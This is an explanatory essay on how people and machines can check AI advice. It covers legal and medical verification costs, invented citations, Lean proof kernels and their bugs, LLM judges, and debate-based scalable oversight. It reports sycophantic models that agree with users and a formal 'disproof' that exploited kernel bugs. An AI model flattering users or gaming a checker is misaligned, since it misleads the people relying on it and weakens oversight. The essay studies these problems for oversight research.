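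Having an LLM play the patient doesn't replace testing with real people. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Someone will have to repeat the trial with current assistants and real participants.

### Do warnings help?

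Many assistants display a notice that they can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on whether people notice false answers, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students took as much diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with a general warning as without one. This is unsurprising, because a warning that applies to every answer can't help anyone tell which ones are wrong.

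Links to sources worked better, since they make checking easier. So did descriptions of where a system tends to fail, which helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. But a company can write such a description only if it has measured its assistant's failures on those tasks.

A warning may not protect the company either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

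### Does checking use up the time saved?

Lawyers usually know enough to check legal advice, but checking takes time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more lawyers have to verify, so the net value of AI is often negligible. Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, defines net value as efficiency gains minus verification costs. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the argument a hypothesis and gives two main reasons for it. AI models can't determine whether a statement is true, and lawyers can't see how the models reached it. Lawyers therefore have to check everything they are responsible for.

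In *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, on the Canadian legal website Slaw, a practitioner replies to Yuvaraj that lawyers already verify everything, including memos from junior colleagues, so only the extra checking should count against AI. The practitioner also argues that AI's value depends on the task and that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks that need little checking from core legal work that needs a lot.

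Suppose a memo takes eight hours by hand: two to find cases, three to read them and three to write. With an AI draft, the lawyer still reads the cases for three hours, then spends an hour looking for cases the AI missed and an hour editing. That saves three hours. But if the AI's cases turn out not to support the argument, the lawyer needs another five hours to find and read new ones, and the memo takes two hours longer than it would by hand. With these numbers, AI saves time on average as long as this happens with fewer than three memos in five. The result could easily be different for a contract or a letter to a client.

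A lawyer who commented on the Slaw article defended Yuvaraj, pointing out that checking an invented case can take a long time because there is nothing to find, and that lawyers must also look for what the AI left out. Nobody in this exchange had measured how long lawyers spend on these checks.

Yuvaraj's least convincing claim is that checking takes more work as efficiency rises. Reading a ten-page draft takes about as long whether the AI wrote it in an hour or a second, and in Huang and colleagues' model the benefit of checking falls as errors become rarer. A lawyer could therefore check less as models improve, but only with good evidence of how rare the errors are. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows less verification when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. *From Process to Evidence* points out that lawyers seldom have such evidence for each task,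 so they must either verify everything or accept a significant risk.

Doctors face a similar trade-off when AI drafts their replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real clinics, doctors and nurses rarely used the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. Many felt the drafts made their work easier, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

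The amount of editing doesn't prove that clinicians caught the mistakes. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of the edits may just have shortened them. A draft that suggests ibuprofen for a sore knee reads well and is right for most people, but it is wrong for a patient with failing kidneys, and a clinician would have to open the patient's record to see the problem. To find out how often clinicians miss such errors, researchers need to give them drafts with known errors.

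Checking works better when the clinician already knows what the text should contain, for example because they have just seen the patient and can remember the conversation. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from recorded speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But editing a draft took 4.5 minutes on average in a simulation, and omissions were especially hard to spot.

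### Invented citations

The best-known errors in AI legal work are citations of cases that don't exist. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since collected court decisions about invented material from dozens of countries. By late November 2026 he had 2,334 (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

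Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and told Robert that better models are largely responsible for the decline. Charlotin also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. However, *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and it can't include inventions that nobody noticed.

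Specialist tools have made such errors too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found false or invented material in 17 to 33% of answers from leading legal research systems, though according to the Slaw reply, such figures are out of date.

Scientists can look up their own references in minutes, but they don't always do so. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. The scientists who cited these works mostly knew how to check them but didn't.

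According to a Stanford study described in Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, the newest models almost never invent references but have become more likely to agree with whatever the user thinks. That is a worse problem for people who can't check the advice. If a tenant suggests that a notice is invalid and the assistant agrees, the tenant has learned little, much as Goldman's novice learns little from an expert who only repeats another expert.

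The legal errors that remain are also harder to see. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports the argument takes a careful reading, and checking whether a later court overturned it usually takes a paid research service. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, an error that only a lawyer who knows the case would notice.

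Suppose 100 briefs from an old model contain 20 invented cases and 10 needless concessions, while 100 from a new model contain 2 invented cases and 8 needless concessions. A person without a lawyer who looks up every case would catch two-thirds of the old model's errors but only a fifth of the new one's. The number of errors that get past that person falls from 10 to 8, a much smaller improvement than the fall in total errors from 30 to 10 suggests.

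### Knowing the business but not the method

Many people who use AI at work know the subject but not the technique. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. An LLM had analysed a television company's sales. For eight tasks, the participants read plain-language accounts of its methods and results and were asked to list anything wrong or missing.

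The conditions for catching errors were unusually favourable. Every task included a note that the AI often made mistakes, participants first had to restate its method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. The researchers had also corrected the accounts of the method where they didn't match the code. Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad business decisions.

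Participants could have spotted many of the flaws without knowing statistics. In one task, the AI had to find how far sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants missed this even though they worked in marketing. Virk and Liu conclude that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. Like the clinicians who reviewed notes, the participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions.

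A second survey presented the analyses in clear steps, and eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw. When each step also came with alternative methods, only four of nine noticed it, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical. With so few people, either result could be partly luck.

The study can't show how well participants told good analyses from bad ones, because all eight contained flaws. Some of the participants' criticisms were mistaken. One manager wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for building it, which is usually a bad idea. Llama 3.1, which wrote the analyses, is well behind current models, so these flaws may now be rarer.

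### How often do assistants guess?

An assistant could spare users some of this work by saying when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with difficult factual questions on subjects such as health, law and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answers wrongly divided by the number it answers wrongly, answers only in part or declines to answer.

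In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, so both models seldom guessed.

This rate doesn't reveal how often a model is wrong overall, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the published figures gives approximate results for Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

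| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Right when it gives a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93% |

(The second row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

By these figures, Claude Fable 5.1 guesses on roughly 70% of the questions it can't answer correctly. It gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but a user who can't tell which answers are wrong would follow 22 wrong ones instead of 5. The better choice depends on what the user does when the assistant declines to answer. Users who can find the right answer elsewhere for more than about 35% of the unanswered questions get more right answers by using Gemini 4 Carbon. Users who can't look elsewhere get more right answers from Claude Fable 5.1, but also more wrong ones.

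Assistants are wrong less often on everyday questions than on this test, because the test leaves out questions that most models can answer. A model that declines to guess could still make errors like the HIV recommendation if it is highly confident in them.

### Compared with what?

For many people, the alternative to an assistant is no expert. Hicks notes that people often represent themselves in court because they can't get a lawyer. Penda Health's patients in Nairobi may have no doctor. If an assistant is right more often than these people would be on their own, it helps them even if they accept everything it tells them. Requiring a professional to check each answer would protect them from the assistant's errors, but they would also lose its advice because they have no professional to check it.

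This is a strong argument, but people without an expert can still get help elsewhere. Bean and colleagues' control group had no expert either, and with a search engine and public health websites they did as well as the people using LLMs, or better. The fair comparison is between what people achieve with an assistant and with the best free alternative. Some people also use both. *Credible, Not Always Correct* found people who posted an AI's legal advice on Reddit for strangers to evaluate before acting on it, though far more often people seemed to act because the advice sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them.

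Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. A person without a lawyer who cites invented cases in a court filing may annoy a judge who would otherwise have been patient.

A randomized trial could show whether people with a real problem and no expert to ask are better off with unverified advice. It should give half of them an assistant and record what happens to them, rather than whether their answers were right. For tenants facing eviction, that means counting how many keep their homes. Since many people already use assistants, the other half might need a guided service built on public information, so that the assistant is compared with a good alternative.

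The trial would also need to be large. If 30% of tenants lose their homes without the assistant and 25% with it, researchers would need about 1,250 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rare harms require far more people, with about 39,000 in each group needed to detect a rise in serious medical harm from 0.2% to 0.3% of users. Researchers would also learn nothing about patients from the trial on tenants. Few universities could afford a trial of that size for each subject, but a company with millions of users could run several.

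## Can another machine do the checking?

A trial can show how often an assistant is right, but not whether the answer a tenant gets today is wrong. A second machine might be able to check that answer. The tenant would then have to trust that machine instead, which helps only if it is easier to trust than the assistant. Some checkers just apply a few fixed rules, while others need nearly as much knowledge as the system they check.

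### Proofs that the reader doesn't have to follow

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed for this job. To prove that the square of an even number is even, one can write the number as 2k and its square as 2 × (2k²). The kernel checks that the definition of "even" permits the first step, that the rules of multiplication permit the second, and that the result also fits the definition.

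The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of how it was found. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course page, describes the design as an untrusted search that produces a certificate for an independent checker. An AI can therefore search by any method, and a reader who understands none of the steps can still rely on the conclusion. In the formula for joint accuracy, the detection rate is close to 100% even for someone who could never have found the proof.

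In October 2026 this kind of check supported a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI's AI, a result that surprised the whole field. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true or false for *n* variables meets a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The AI found a method whose exponent is roughly n × (log log n)/√(log n). The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

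The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) came with a Lean proof. Two days later, the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the argument himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Anthropic had by then released its own refutation and two researchers had posted simpler ones, so he had evidence beyond the Lean proof. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simpler proof.

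### What the kernel leaves to experts

Lean can confirm that someone has proved a statement, but The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that it can't confirm that the statement is the intended one. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 6 − 20 gives 0. Karazoupis used such a subtraction in place of the requirement that the two primes add up to the target, so 3 + 3 counted as a solution for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it did prove the statement Karazoupis had written.

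Reading the statement usually takes far less work than reading the proof, but it can still be a big job. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file that states the theorem depends on more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the crucial definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully. The post also looks at 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

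The Lean proof about 3-SAT also differs from the paper. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Lean version has (log log n)² where the paper has log log n, so the method it establishes is slower. Both versions refute the hypothesis, but a reader needs some mathematics to see that this difference is harmless and the one in the Goldbach example is not.

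A written proof can also contain a mistake that the Lean version avoids. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem holds even if the written proof is wrong. But a student who learns the method from the written proof relies on an argument that Lean didn't check.

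The Lean manual recommends that a trusted person write the statement before anyone supplies a proof. A tool called comparator then checks that the proof is for exactly that statement. The expert then has only a short document to get right.

Kernels can have bugs, too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The proof passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a checker written by a different programmer. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in an outdated copy of nanoda. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that extra checkers were worth the trouble. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed, and he preferred smaller kernels.

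The evidence soon became more favourable to extra checkers. Lean's developers used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent. Users still have to trust these programs, but the same few programs check every theorem, so experts can concentrate on them and each repair protects all users.

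### Correct papers that their authors don't understand

A field can know that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. Authors may now submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. The *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions, while STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665.

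Understanding matters because a theorem's formal statement seldom spells out its consequences. Fortnow explains that the new method doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. He also says that results which depended on the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily get both points wrong. A recorded talk is limited evidence of understanding, though, since authors may use AI to organise it and nobody can interrupt with a question.

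### Checks that cover part of an answer

Most advice can't come with a complete proof, but a machine can often check part of it. For example, looking up a legal citation catches invented cases but not misused ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this limit applies generally. Software can compare a claim with a source, but it has no source for checking an AI's judgment about conflicting evidence.

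Tests of computer code have a similar gap. Suppose a program calculates a child's dose of paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram, and the programmer forgets to convert pounds to kilograms. A child who weighs 20 kg should get 300 mg, but if a parent enters the weight as 44 pounds, the program recommends 660 mg. The program doesn't crash, and it passes both a test that enters 20 kg and a check that no dose exceeds 1,000 mg. A test that enters the same weight in both units and compares the doses would catch the mistake, but only if someone thought to write it.

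Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs because they break an unwritten rule about how the software should behave. They rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using LLMs to find them, and the simplest worked best. An LLM is a promising critic here because it can back up an objection with an input that makes the program fail, and a programmer can run that input without trusting the LLM.

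### An AI that grades another AI

When no such demonstration is possible, someone has to trust the AI critic's opinion. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely an AI critic's opinions match those of physicians. Patients at two Mayo Clinic sites had sent an AI assistant 1,285 questions and other messages around the time of surgery, for example about fasting or wound care. Two physicians rated each reply separately and settled any differences by discussion. An LLM judge then rated the same replies.

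| Physicians' verdict | Judge passed the reply | Judge rejected the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (928) | 878 | 50 |
| Incorrect (357) | 35 | 322 |

The judge caught 90% of the incorrect replies and rejected 5% of the correct ones. Of all the replies, 28% were incorrect, but of the 913 that the judge passed, only 3.8% were. The judge was almost ten times as likely to pass a correct reply as an incorrect one. The raters of the teaching videos were only 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct score as a wrong one.

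However, the researchers helped the judge a lot by giving it approved clinical material and a step-by-step version of the physicians' own criteria. They also counted replies as "incorrect" if they were incomplete or failed to give an answer, and such replies are probably easier to spot than a plausible wrong dose. Results elsewhere are less impressive. In a study cited by Collaco and colleagues, the best LLM judge matched clinicians on only four of 11 criteria. That study used questions from community health workers, whose position is closer to the nurse's.

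A clinic could still save a lot of work with a judge this good. Physicians who reviewed only the 372 rejected replies would find 322 of the 357 errors. They could estimate how many errors remained by checking a random sample of the 913 replies that passed.

### When the adviser and the checker share a mistake

The assistant and the judge in that study both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Collaco and colleagues warn that such a pair may make the same errors. Suppose an adviser gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and each checker misses 10% of errors. If the checkers' misses are independent, a few checkers remove almost every error. Now suppose that half of the errors come from something false that the adviser and all the checkers learned in training. The checkers miss all 50 of those and still catch 90% of the rest:

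| Number of checkers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One | 10 | 55 |
| Two | 1 | 50.5 |
| Three | 0.1 | 50.05 |

With shared errors, the second and third checkers catch almost no further errors, and no number of similar checkers would bring the number of undetected errors below 50. A hospital could easily overlook this problem if it tested a checker using only planted errors of the unshared kind. It would measure a detection rate of 90%, although the checker catches only 45% of the adviser's real errors.

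Even proof checkers can share errors. When the Collatz "disproof" exposed the bug in Lean's kernel, a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its programmer had copied that part of the design. Nanoda's programmer had not copied it, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

In the HIV case, asking more LLMs might therefore help less than giving one checker information the adviser didn't have, such as the full guideline or the patient's hospital notes.

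LLM judges also need clear criteria, which some questions lack. Collaco and colleagues caution that these judges may be less reliable on subjective clinical questions than on those with objective criteria.

### Helping a weaker judge

Scalable oversight is research on ways for a person, or a weaker AI, to judge the work of a stronger AI. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. In critique, a model lists the flaws in an answer. Both methods rely on flaws being easier to recognise than to find. If one model argued for starting HIV drugs today, its opponent could point to the exception for cryptococcal meningitis, and the nurse could look it up. But the opponent has to argue against a recommendation even when it is right, and may do so convincingly.

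Debate has worked well under some conditions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about stories that only the debating models could read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. The models could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some facts they could rely on.

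In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a harder and more realistic situation, in which people know which answer the AI favours and know that it is usually right. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, talked to an OpenAI model from 2023, then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four.

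People answered 55% of the questions correctly alone and 71% with the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. They correctly answered only 72 of the 192 questions that the model had initially got wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions or pieced together the answer by questioning the model in different ways, so some did detect its errors.

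Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for the others). It also made them generally less inclined to move towards the model's answer, which can lower their accuracy when the model is right.

In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Current models might argue better than the 2023 ones, but that helps a judge only if it gives the correct answer an advantage over the wrong one.

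### Which advice can take a checkable form

A machine can check advice without much expertise of its own if someone can write down beforehand what would make the advice wrong. Mathematicians can do this completely for a theorem, and programmers can do it for many properties of software. In medicine and law, it is usually possible for only part of the advice:

| Advice | What a machine can check | What still takes judgment |
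|---|---|---|
| "Give this child 300 mg" | The dose for the child's weight | Whether the child needs the drug |
| "This eviction notice is invalid" | Whether the notice gave enough days | Whether a court will believe the tenant |
| "Start HIV drugs today" | Whether the record contains a listed reason to wait | Whether the list and the record are complete |
| "This research is worth funding" | Whether the cited papers exist | Almost everything else |

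An AI could extend what machines can check by reading the HIV guidelines and drafting a rule for every exception, such as the one about cryptococcal meningitis. If there were 40 exceptions, a specialist would review 40 rules once, and simple software could then compare every recommendation with them. The nurse wouldn't have to judge the AI's medical reasoning, and the software would repeat the AI's mistakes only if the specialist had approved them. But the software would miss any exception that the guidelines leave out and any infection that nobody has diagnosed.

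This approach doesn't work for forecasts or close decisions between treatments, because nobody can list in advance what would make them wrong for a particular patient. A second AI can offer another opinion, but we can learn how reliable that opinion is only by comparing many such opinions with what happened to the patients.
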